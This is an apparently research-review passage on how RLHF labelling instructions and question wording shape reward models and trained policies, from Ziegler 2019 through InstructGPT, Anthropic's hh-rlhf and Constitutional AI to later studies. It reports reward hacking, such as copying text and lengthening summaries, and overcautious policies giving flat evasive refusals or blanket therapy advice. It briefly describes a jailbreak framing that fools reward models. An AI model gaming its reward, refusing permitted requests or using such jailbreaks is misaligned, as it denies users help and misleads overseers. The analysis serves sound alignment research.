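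If labellers always chose an accurate summary over an inaccurate one and otherwise chose at random, the copying model would win 50% of comparisons plus half its accuracy lead over the paraphrasing model. That gives 75% on Reddit and 65% on news, while its actual win rates were 80% and 74%. With samples of 30 the estimate is rough, but it suggests that labellers' preference for accuracy accounts for most of the copying model's advantage.

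Accuracy explains less well why labellers preferred copied summaries to human-written ones, so Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that labellers took a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quicker than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful or covers what matters. On the Reddit task, two labellers picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, compared with 38% for a labeller and a researcher, 61% for two researchers, and 25% for guessing. The labellers seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', although the margins of error are wide.

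Careless labelling was hard to catch in time because labels went into training while the policy was still changing. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

An accident on another task shows how directly instructions to labellers can shape a policy that never receives them. Labellers had to choose the most positive continuation of a story and treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, and because both were reversed, the language stayed fluent. Training ran overnight while the researchers slept, and the policy learned to produce what labellers would have rated lowest. By morning it wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

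### Training the labellers

A year later, several of the same researchers tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), this time aiming to bring the labellers' standard closer to their own. They collected labels in large batches between rounds of model training, which left time to check the labels. During paid training, new labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons, and why. Afterwards they could ask questions in a shared chat room and at office hours, and the researchers dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

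The instructions also grew to list six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Labellers had to write down what they understood each summary to mean before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had read the post first, and it gave them a reason to read each summary as its eventual reader would, instead of matching it against the source.

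On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are not comparable with the 2019 ones because each choice was between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%. Copying was no longer the dominant strategy. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also occurred, in the same order, in the post. RLHF lowered this share slightly for their larger model, from 49% to 46%, and raised it for the smaller one, from 49% to 53%.

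Better labelling cannot explain all of the improvement. The larger model had almost nine times as many parameters as GPT-2, and both models had learned from human-written summaries before RLHF began. In the 2019 experiment, learning from such summaries first cut copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%, even under the old instructions.

The baseline that copies a post's first three sentences is better evidence that the labellers' standard had changed. The 2019 labellers almost always preferred it to human-written summaries of Reddit posts. In the 2020 evaluations, this kind of copying did poorly on Reddit, though the researchers had also filtered the posts and their summaries.

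On news articles, the baseline still scored higher than the reference summaries, with an average rating of 6.23 out of 7 against 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues checked a sample of 143 judgements for problems. In 20 of them, the labeller had preferred the copied sentences by at least three points, mostly for good reasons. Thirteen of those reference summaries left out a key point, often because they were written as if the reader had seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article. So the 2019 labellers' preference for copied news sentences may have been partly sound judgement.

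The new procedure did not remove every shortcut. When people made small edits that improved a summary, the larger reward model gave the edited version a higher score 83% of the time, about as often as human evaluators chose it. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, it did so only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for humans. The policy learned to write longer summaries, although concision was fifth on the labellers' list. Adjusting for length lowered the policy's win rate against human-written summaries by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%.

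### InstructGPT's two rankings

Summaries can be checked against a source, but a general assistant handles requests where helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so someone has to decide which comes first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a project in which about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Most prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models. The contractors were told to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

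Suppose a customer asks for an advertisement saying that a herbal tea cures insomnia. Answer A makes the claim, while answer B praises the tea's taste and says that some people find it relaxing. A should win under the training priority because it does what the customer wanted, but B should usually win under the evaluation instructions. Under those instructions, a less truthful or harmless answer should win only if it is much more helpful, the shortfall in truthfulness or harmlessness is slight, and the task is outside high-stakes fields such as medicine, law or lending. In borderline cases, labellers were supposed to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

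Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. But training for these would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not decided how to do that. The acceptable level of risk varies by application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests.

This affects how to read the headline result, that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. In one respect the result is stronger than it looks, because the evaluators used a standard that the reward model had not learned, and a policy that had merely exploited the training instructions should have done worse by that standard. But the criteria conflicted on few prompts. Labellers marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as involving sensitive content, and most kinds of harmful output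 were too rare in the evaluation for a statistically significant comparison. An 85% win rate on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how the policy behaves when the criteria conflict.

Where Ouyang and colleagues did test for a conflict, InstructGPT's behaviour reflected the priority given to helpfulness in training. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to write respectfully, but much more when asked to be toxic. They say that following harmful instructions is perhaps the model's greatest limitation. Putting helpfulness first did not make the model less truthful on ordinary tasks. When the answer had to be based on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

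When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers may have rewarded hedged answers in general, which would have taught the reward model to score them highly. This would be an effect of the labelling instructions, separate from any effect of the task prompts.

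When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model said there was no clear answer and summarised what "some experts" believe. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which few prompts contained a false premise. The evaluation instructions did cover such questions, using the example of one that wrongly assumes a politician went to prison. They told labellers that a good answer refutes the premise rather than calling the matter unclear. Such an instruction can have little effect on training unless labellers see prompts to which it applies.

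The researchers also changed the instructions during the project as they clarified confusing points and revised what they wanted to measure. The reward model was therefore trained on choices labellers had made under somewhat different rules, and its input did not include which rules applied to each choice.

### More helpful, or more harmful

At Anthropic, the difference between the rules was deliberate and much larger. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built the data now known as hh-rlhf, which later researchers also searched for signs of sycophancy. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from the reply they picked.

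In the helpfulness task, labellers asked for advice or help with a piece of work and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other task, red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* reply, which counted as the worse one in training.

Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. When the researchers later labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

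Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored far below chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. A model trained only on helpfulness gives high scores to replies that assist with a robbery, while one trained only on harmlessness tends to give useful answers low scores.

A reply that didn't answer the question could score well or badly depending on the prompt. In one test question, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The reward models strongly favoured a confident account with the wrong number of electors over the better reply, which admitted to not knowing. But a reply like "I can't answer that" to a hostile message was probably enough for a very good score.

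Early in the project, many of the policies exploited this by giving the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for what they call a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it.

Crowdworkers in the red-teaming task compared replies by harmfulness, which gave no advantage to a refusal that included an explanation and an alternative. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house without a key. One reply gives instructions, another only refuses, and a third refuses, explains why and suggests calling the neighbour. Both refusals look less harmful than the instructions, so both end up with high scores. They differ from each other mainly in ways the crowdworkers weren't asked to judge. If 60 out of 100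 crowdworkers consider the longer refusal slightly more harmful because it discusses the break-in, the shorter one scores higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

The flat refusal is also much easier to learn. A policy only has to recognise a hostile message and repeat the same sentence, whereas a good explanation has to fit the request. The training objective did little to keep the policy close to its starting point, because Bai and colleagues used a penalty weight λ of just 0.001. In the idealised formula for the trained policy, a score advantage of 0.01 would multiply the odds of a reply by e^10, or about 22,000. Real training stops far short of that, but a small score advantage can still make a reply much more likely.

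Because crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, each choice also steered the conversation in a more harmful direction, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a hostile user. The comparisons therefore taught the reward model what to avoid but little about what to do instead. Bai and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to explore the model's weaknesses fully, and because some crowdworkers in early trials got confused when they had to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one.

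As a partial fix, Bai and colleagues trained the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They recommended that others ask people to choose the best reply.

Some independent evidence suggests that refusal itself is rewarded in these data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small open reward model, one trained with hh-rlhf and one without. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the score with the others held constant. Training on hh-rlhf changed the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09 points, and the reward for refusing also rose. Since harmlessness was held constant when estimating the effect of refusal, refusals seem to have earned more than their harmlessness accounts for.

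That conclusion depends on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, and the reward model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs. On the pairs where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time, so Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noisy or ambiguous data.

### Constitutional AI

Eight months after describing the problem, the Anthropic team proposed a remedy in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They write that evasiveness ultimately arose because crowdworkers rewarded it. This is true, but the crowdworkers were answering the question Anthropic had given them. The new method replaced both the question and the crowdworkers.

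Constitutional AI begins with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a hostile prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The model then notes in its critique that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and its rewritten answer advises against the idea for both reasons. The policy is trained on many such revisions, so it has already practised explaining its refusals before any comparisons are made.

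Next, the policy wrote two answers to each hostile prompt, and a language model chose the better one according to a principle. The "constitution" contained about ten such principles, whose wording later researchers varied. A reward model learned from these choices and from human judgements of helpfulness. No human labelled any answer as harmful for this training. Unlike in the red-teaming task, the evaluator looked for the best answer to a hostile message, and an explanation could count in an answer's favour.

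Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could make such judgements. They added 217 difficult comparisons to an older set of 221, including some where an evasive answer was worse than a harmless and helpful one. The largest models were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they reasoned step by step before choosing.

In the main evaluation, crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to those trained on the earlier human harmfulness labels. It was less harmful at any given level of helpfulness, so the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was less severe than in the first project.

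The crowdworkers in this evaluation had a new instruction to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Bai and colleagues point out that this narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between the old helpful-and-harmless assistant and one trained only to be helpful. The old assistant had been trained on preferences collected without that instruction.

Some of the new model's advantage therefore comes from a change in what counted as a good answer. This is reasonable if the new standard is right, but the scores do not show how the two methods would compare under the original question. The experiment also changed the starting model and the evaluator along with the question, so the contribution of each is unknown.

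### Hidden context

Anthropic trained its first assistant on a dataset that pooled crowdworkers' answers to two opposed questions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) gives a general account of what can go wrong, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Both the passages in the QuALITY experiment and the question each crowdworker had to answer fit this definition.

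In the earlier example of the user who wants to enter a neighbour's house, one reply gives instructions and another refuses with an explanation. One hundred people say which of these two replies is more helpful, and 80 pick the instructions. Another hundred say which is less harmful, and 90 pick the refusal. The reward model receives the user's message and the replies, but not the question people were asked. The last column of the table assumes λ = 1 and a policy that gives the two replies equally often before training.

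| Comparisons used | Votes for instructions | Votes for refusal | Refusal's score lead | Instructions given after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 80 | 20 | −1.39 | 80% |
| Harmlessness only | 10 | 90 | +2.20 | 10% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 90 | 110 | +0.20 | 45% |
| Both, with twice as many for helpfulness | 170 | 130 | −0.27 | 57% |

Each group has a clear opinion, but the pooled scores are almost level. A developer who saw only the lead of 0.20 might conclude that people find the choice difficult. The ranking also depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collected. Doubling the helpfulness data puts the burglary instructions ahead, even though no labeller's preferences have changed.

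Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning combines hidden contexts as a voting rule called the Borda count would, ranking each option by how often it beats the others across all voters. With two options, this is a majority vote. Developers who pool data gathered under different aims therefore combine those aims by this rule, whether or not they intend to.

The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a reward model can often infer from the message which question the labeller was asked. In hh-rlhf, hostile messages nearly always came with the question about harm and ordinary requests with the question about help. Bai and colleagues suggested that their reward models did roughly this, first classifying the conversation and then scoring it accordingly. Larger models handled mixed data better, perhaps because they distinguished the two kinds of conversation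 more accurately.

But the guess can fail, and some users try to make it fail. A jailbreak is a message written to get around a model's safety training, for instance by presenting a request for burglary instructions as help with a novel. If the message resembles those from the helpfulness task, the reward model may score the replies by how helpful they are and so give a higher score to a reply that contains the instructions.

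*Distributional Preference Learning* examines this failure in reward models trained on Anthropic's pooled data. It proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In the burglary example, if the refusal scores 0, the instructions score 1.39 by one standard and −2.20 by the other. The developer can tell from this wide spread that something is missing from the input. A cautious developer can then rank answers by the low end of their range, which puts the refusal well ahead whatever the mix of data. In the experiments, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, and cautious scoring made the reward models less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

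An estimated range may be wide because evaluators answered different questions, held different values or made mistakes. The width alone does not show which of these happened, and caution is not always the right response. *Distributional Preference Learning* also leaves open when the estimated ranges are accurate.

Developers who know the hidden context can address it more directly by recording the question labellers were asked for each comparison and including it in the reward model's input. They then have to decide which question applies to each new message, whereas with pooled data this depended on the proportions of the data.

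### What developers publish now

Outsiders can trace these habits to the labelling because the developers published their instructions or described them in detail. Few developers do this now. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. The buyer and the vendor agree on the instructions privately, and the default contract often forbids the buyer to release the resulting data. The largest recent sets of human comparisons released for a model come from Nvidia's HelpSteer project, which continued into 2025. In 2026, Lambert's example of published instructions was still InstructGPT's, from 2022.

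## Changing only the question: experiments on how judgements are collected

The projects at OpenAI and Anthropic changed several things at once, so they can't show how much the question mattered. Other researchers have tried to isolate its effect by collecting different kinds of judgement on the same, or nearly the same, answers. Some of these experiments only examine the labels, while others use them to select answers or train a policy. Only the second kind can show whether changing the question changes a model's behaviour.

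### Two questions about one pair

Suppose a user asks how to remove a tick. Answer A gives five clear steps, covers aftercare and explains when to see a doctor, but its first step, smothering the tick in petroleum jelly so that it lets go, is bad advice. Answer B says only to grip the tick close to the skin with fine tweezers and pull it straight out, which is correct.

One hundred evaluators say which answer is better overall. Thirty of them notice the mistake in answer A, and ten of those choose A anyway because the rest of it is so useful. Of the 70 who miss the mistake, 55 choose A, so A wins by 65 votes to 35.

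Another hundred say which answer contains fewer errors. Because they are looking for errors, 60 of them find the mistake, and all 60 choose B. The other 40 see nothing wrong with either answer, and 30 of them pick A because it sounds more expert. B wins by 70 votes to 30.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a reward ln(65/35), or 0.62, higher than the other answer's on the first question and 0.85 lower on the second. If the policy initially gives the two answers equally often and λ is 1, training on the first set of votes raises A's share to 65%, and training on the second lowers it to 30%.

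The second question made more people notice the mistake and stopped those who noticed from forgiving it. If 60 people had noticed the mistake while answering the first question, and a third of them had still forgiven it, A would have received about 51 votes. So A lost about 14 of its 35 lost votes because more people noticed the mistake. A developer could shift those votes to B without changing the question, by giving evaluators more time or a search engine.

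Asking about errors also has a drawback, because an answer that says very little contains few errors. An answer of just "See a doctor" would beat both A and B on this question. Asking which answer is more persuasive would split the judgements differently again.

### Confident answers and overlooked errors

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked two separate groups of crowdworkers different questions about the same 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other checked each text for ten types of error and was told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

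The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request had much smaller effects. A reward model trained on the overall ratings would therefore have received only a weak signal about accuracy.

The error checks were also an imperfect measure of accuracy. To test whether people were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different request. People correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither error depends on the request. A poor general impression of an answer seems to have affected how people judged specific errors.

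A confident tone had a similar effect in the other direction. The researchers used hidden instructions to make five models answer either cautiously or assertively, and crowdworkers again checked the answers for errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves.

| Style instruction | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
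| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The style instruction also changed the content of the answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of answers written without a style instruction. This makes comparing the two columns within each style more useful than comparing across styles. The gap between the columns grows from about 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones.

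There are reasons to be cautious about those figures. If the researchers spread their 300 checks evenly over the five styles they tested, which also included simple and complex language, each of their rates is based on about 60 answers. They also knew what they were testing. In the first experiment, they combined several people's checks by taking the most common verdict, so an error that one person found and three missed would not have been counted. If they did the same here, the crowdworkers' rates understate how many errors at least one of them noticed.

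Another comparison did hold the answers fixed. People who checked for errors also gave an overall rating at the end, and their ratings matched the error marks more closely than did ratings from people who had judged only overall quality. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist influenced the ratings. But some of this closer match would occur without any such influence, because the same people gave both the error marks and the ratings. Someone who dislikes an answer may mark more errors in it and also rate it lower.

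The average ratings avoid that problem. People who gave only an overall rating put Falcon 40B slightly ahead of MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76. People who first checked for errors put MPT ahead, by 3.77 to 3.66. Falcon's answers contained more irrelevant material, misstatements of the request and formatting errors, so checking for errors would be expected to lower its rating relative to MPT's. The shift is small, but it is in that direction, and it reversed the order of the top two models.

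These experiments concern labels. For evidence about training, Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with models trained in other ways. Llama 2's answers were more assertive than the other models' answers with the same quality rating. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in their developers, data and size.

### Ratings, rankings and ordinary inconsistency

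Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose one option over another but rate the rejected one higher. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use such reversals to argue that evaluators often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, the same people could form different preferences when asked to rate options than when asked to rank them.

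In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected judgements of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in two ways. One was a rating from 1 to 7 for each answer on its own, and the other was a choice between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. They then converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4, and compared these with the direct choices.

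| Result of the two formats | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the formats disagree in about 60% of cases, most of which involve a tie. Ties also account for most disagreements between people who answer the same question in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026). Of the pairs on which human annotators differed, 63% had a tie from one annotator and a clear choice from another. Outright reversals are much rarer in Bansal's data, but among the pairs for which people named a winner in both formats, about a third had opposite winners.

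Some disagreement would have appeared even if the researchers had asked the same question twice, so it is unclear how much came from the change of format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of repeated judgements. Participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

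Someone who picks the better-liked answer 80% of the time would, on average, repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), which is the rate observed here. The test counted a switch to "about the same" as a failure to repeat, so some of the inconsistency came from people losing their preference rather than reversing it. People repeated their choice in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called an answer much better, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance, but the researchers evaluated their preference predictor only on the "much better" cases.

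People may agree with one another about as often as with themselves. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on 71.4% of verdicts about long research reports. The task was different, so this figure can't be compared closely with the rate of self-agreement, but both suggest that a single label shouldn't be treated as a fixed fact about an answer.

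Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's choice matched the majority of three others who had answered the same ranking question. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and rankings was 63.1%, made up of 40.6% full agreement and half of the 45.0% where only one format gave "equal". On this measure, switching between ratings and rankings produced no more disagreement than there was between people answering the same ranking question.

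The formats may still differ in a consistent direction, which an overall agreement rate would not show. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people weigh qualities such as density and accuracy differently when rating answers than when comparing them. Their evidence comes from individual cases and is conflicting. According to the abstract, people rate dense answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare. In a later example, people who compared the answers favoured the denser one, while those who rated them penalised it.

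The answers were also hard to tell apart in quality. People's ratings and rankings agreed 40.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected if the two were unrelated, given how often each format produced a tie or a win for either side. The experiment is therefore most informative about close pairs, and less so about cases where one answer is clearly better.

Repeat judgements can help a developer find unreliable labels. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two existing datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people at random would also reverse some verdicts, so not all of this figure reflects unreliable judgement. Repeat judgements also don't reveal when annotators consistently interpret a question in different ways. Somebody who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and somebody who always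 reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both be perfectly consistent, even though they are answering different questions.

### Judging answers together or one at a time

When two answers are equally good and the evaluator has to pick one, the choice must rest on something other than quality. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) examined what that might be for language model judges. Four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, either compared two answers or scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

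The first experiment used answers of equal quality. Each prompt included three formatting rules, such as a required number of paragraphs, and a program confirmed that both answers followed all of them. The judge prompt told the models to consider only the formatting and allowed them to declare a tie. The models declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons, but when they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score 85 to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, they tended to favour whichever answer a model had rewritten to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering.

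The next test used ordinary questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts with answers from six chatbots. After each judge picked a winner, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions to keep its facts and mistakes unchanged. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately.

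Scoring answers separately therefore looks much safer, but a coarse scale would also produce few switches. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its verdict, but it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. The researchers partly addressed this with a third test, in which they took answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules and made them assertive. Separate scoring still identified the better answer about as often as before, while direct comparison became much less accurate, especially when the weaker answer broke only one or two rules. So the scale was fine enough to reflect real faults, at least when a program could check them.

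The 35% figure is harder to interpret. The three styles had almost the same effect in direct comparisons: 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for wordiness and 34.9% for flattery. Such different changes are unlikely to match so closely, so the judges may have been responding partly to something the rewrites shared, such as o3-mini's smoother prose. A neutral rewrite by the same model would show how much of the effect came from the styles themselves. The "flattering" rewrites are also only loosely related to sycophancy as defined earlier, because the instructions called for politeness and encouragement, not agreement with a false belief.

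Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of low-ranked chatbots more assertive, and those chatbots moved up a ranking based on direct comparisons. Someone who knows about this weakness can therefore exploit it. The study did not train a policy, so it leaves open whether a policy would learn to exploit the weakness during training. That depends on how often the policy's own answers vary in traits such as assertiveness, and on whether the reward model learns the pattern.

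### From different labels to different models

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B. People compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new instructions.

When people made this comparison by choosing between two answers, a randomly drawn Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Using the reward model trained on ratings to select the answer raised this to 39.2%, and using the one trained on rankings raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the answers one at a time, the two reward models produced almost equal gains of 5 and 4.3 points. A developer would therefore conclude that rankings make much better training data if they tested only with direct comparisons, but not if they tested only with ratings.

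The advantage of rankings under direct comparison could mean that the reward model had learned what people look for when they see two answers side by side. It could also come from differences in training, since the rankings reward model ignored ties and learned from pairs, while the ratings one learned to predict a number. Bansal and colleagues report that the mismatch remained when they converted the ratings into pairs before training, which makes this second explanation less likely. Best-of-64 leaves the policy unchanged, but they found the same pattern after training Alpaca on the selected answers.

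The most direct test of judge prompts is in *AIR* (2025). He, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score answers from 0 to 9 under six different prompts, then turned each set of scores into pairs of better and worse answers. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. The instructions and the number of training pairs were the same each time.

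In the simplest prompt, the judge saw one answer and gave it a score. In the other five, it saw two answers at once and scored both. Some of these five also described what each score should mean, required the judge to list pros and cons first, or did both. The most detailed required it to work through a checklist written for the particular request.

The table gives the trained models' average over five benchmarks on a 100-point scale. The second and third columns are repeats with a different judge, Qwen2.5 72B, and with different instructions. (Three of the averages printed for the repeats do not match the benchmark scores beside them, so all the averages here are recalculated from those scores.)

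| Judge prompt | Main run | Different judge | Different instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| One answer, score only | 43.5 | 43.4 | 42.7 |
| Two answers, scores only | 41.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Two answers, score descriptions | 41.3 | 41.8 | 41.3 |
| Two answers, pros and cons | 41.8 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| Two answers, descriptions and pros and cons | 41.2 | 41.0 | 41.9 |
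| Two answers, checklist | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.5 |

Judging one answer at a time beat the best of the other prompts by 0.7 to 1.7 points in all three runs. The judge gave a numerical score in every case, so the advantage must come from seeing a single answer, not from using a scale. This fits what Tripathi and colleagues found about distraction, although nobody checked whether the models trained on side-by-side scores had become more assertive or wordier. The advantage also appears on LiveBench, where a program can check the answers, so it is not entirely due to the judge favouring the same kinds of answers as the GPT-4 models that graded three of the other benchmarks.

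The effects of the added instructions are less certain. Asking for pros and cons helped slightly in two runs and hurt in the third. Score descriptions made almost no consistent difference. Variation of about half a point between runs may be noise, and the table includes no repeated training runs to measure it.

The checklist came last in every run, and the paper takes this as evidence that detailed criteria restrict a judge's view of quality. But a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the checklist questions, so the judge may instead have been following a poor checklist. The experiment also tested extra guidance only in prompts that showed two answers, which leaves open whether it would help or hurt a judge that sees one.

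*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), by contrast, reports that reward models improve substantially when their training data are verified and follow clear annotation protocols. This does not contradict the result from He and colleagues, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* combined clear protocols with other kinds of quality control and measured reward models, whereas He and colleagues measured policies. Neither result supports the idea that longer instructions are better in themselves.

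This is the strongest evidence from experiments on language models that the wording of a judge prompt affects a trained policy. The choice of prompt changed the result by 2 to 3 points, while training on any of the six sets of labels improved the starting model by more than 6. The benchmarks measure general ability, so they can't show whether a prompt made the model more persuasive when wrong or more inclined to agree with its users.

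### Rewording the question in a driving game

*AIR* used model judges. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used human evaluators and followed the whole process, from the wording of a question to the behaviour of a trained system, but in a simple driving game. A vehicle moves on a grid, loses a point for each move, and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught people these rules and then showed them pairs of short paths.

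Suppose one path takes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a score of −1. The other takes three moves straight towards the destination and collects nothing, for a score of −3. The first has earned more points so far, but the second reflects better decisions. People who judge by points and people who judge by decisions will choose differently, although both groups want the vehicle to score as highly as possible.

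Three groups of nine people each answered a different question. The first group answered a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" The second chose the path with "better immediate outcomes", and the third chose the path that reflected "better decision-making". The outcomes wording had a small but statistically significant effect, moving people towards judging by points. The decision-making wording also moved choices in the intended direction, but that shift could have been due to chance. People already tended to judge by decisions under the neutral question, which left less room for change.

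The researchers then learned a reward function from each set of choices, assuming what people had based those choices on, and computed the best way to drive according to it. When the assumption matched the wording of a reworded question, that question led to near-perfect driving more often than the neutral one did under the same assumption. This was true of both reworded questions, so changing a few words affected how the vehicle drove. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a statistical test, and each group was small.

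A second version of the game showed that the effect of a question's wording can be hard to predict. This version added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision can have a bad result. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", intending them to consider where each path was likely to lead. The question instead moved their choices significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions. When luck affects results this much, the timing of the question may also matter, because people who already know the result may judge the decision by it.

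It is uncertain how far these results apply to chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most feedback on language models concerns a single answer, so the distinction between counting the points earned so far and judging the quality of decisions largely disappears. The distinction should matter more for systems that carry out long tasks, where an evaluator may see only some of the steps.

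The team also trained labellers, with ten people in each group. Labellers learned to calculate either the points earned along a path or the quality of its decisions, then practised with feedback. Both kinds of training changed people's choices as intended, and the effect was much clearer than that of rewording the question. When people took the same lessons before a different game, about a spaceship, the lesson about points still worked but the one about decisions did not. The researchers suspect that calculating decision quality, which was harder, had tired people out.

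Training people to judge by decisions also led to better driving in the original game. Training them to count points led to worse driving than no such training, even though it brought their choices closer to the researchers' assumption. The researchers' explanation is that labels comparing only the points earned on short stretches of road can leave parts of the scoring system undetermined, however carefully people count.

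## Prompts in which the user is wrong: sycophancy in the Claude 2 reward model

A user's message can influence a comparison as much as the question put to evaluators, especially when the message contains a mistake. The choice is then between an answer that corrects the mistake and one that goes along with it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) was the first detailed study of how human comparisons and a working reward model treat such messages. Most of the team worked at Anthropic and could test the reward model used to train Claude 2, the company's assistant at the time.

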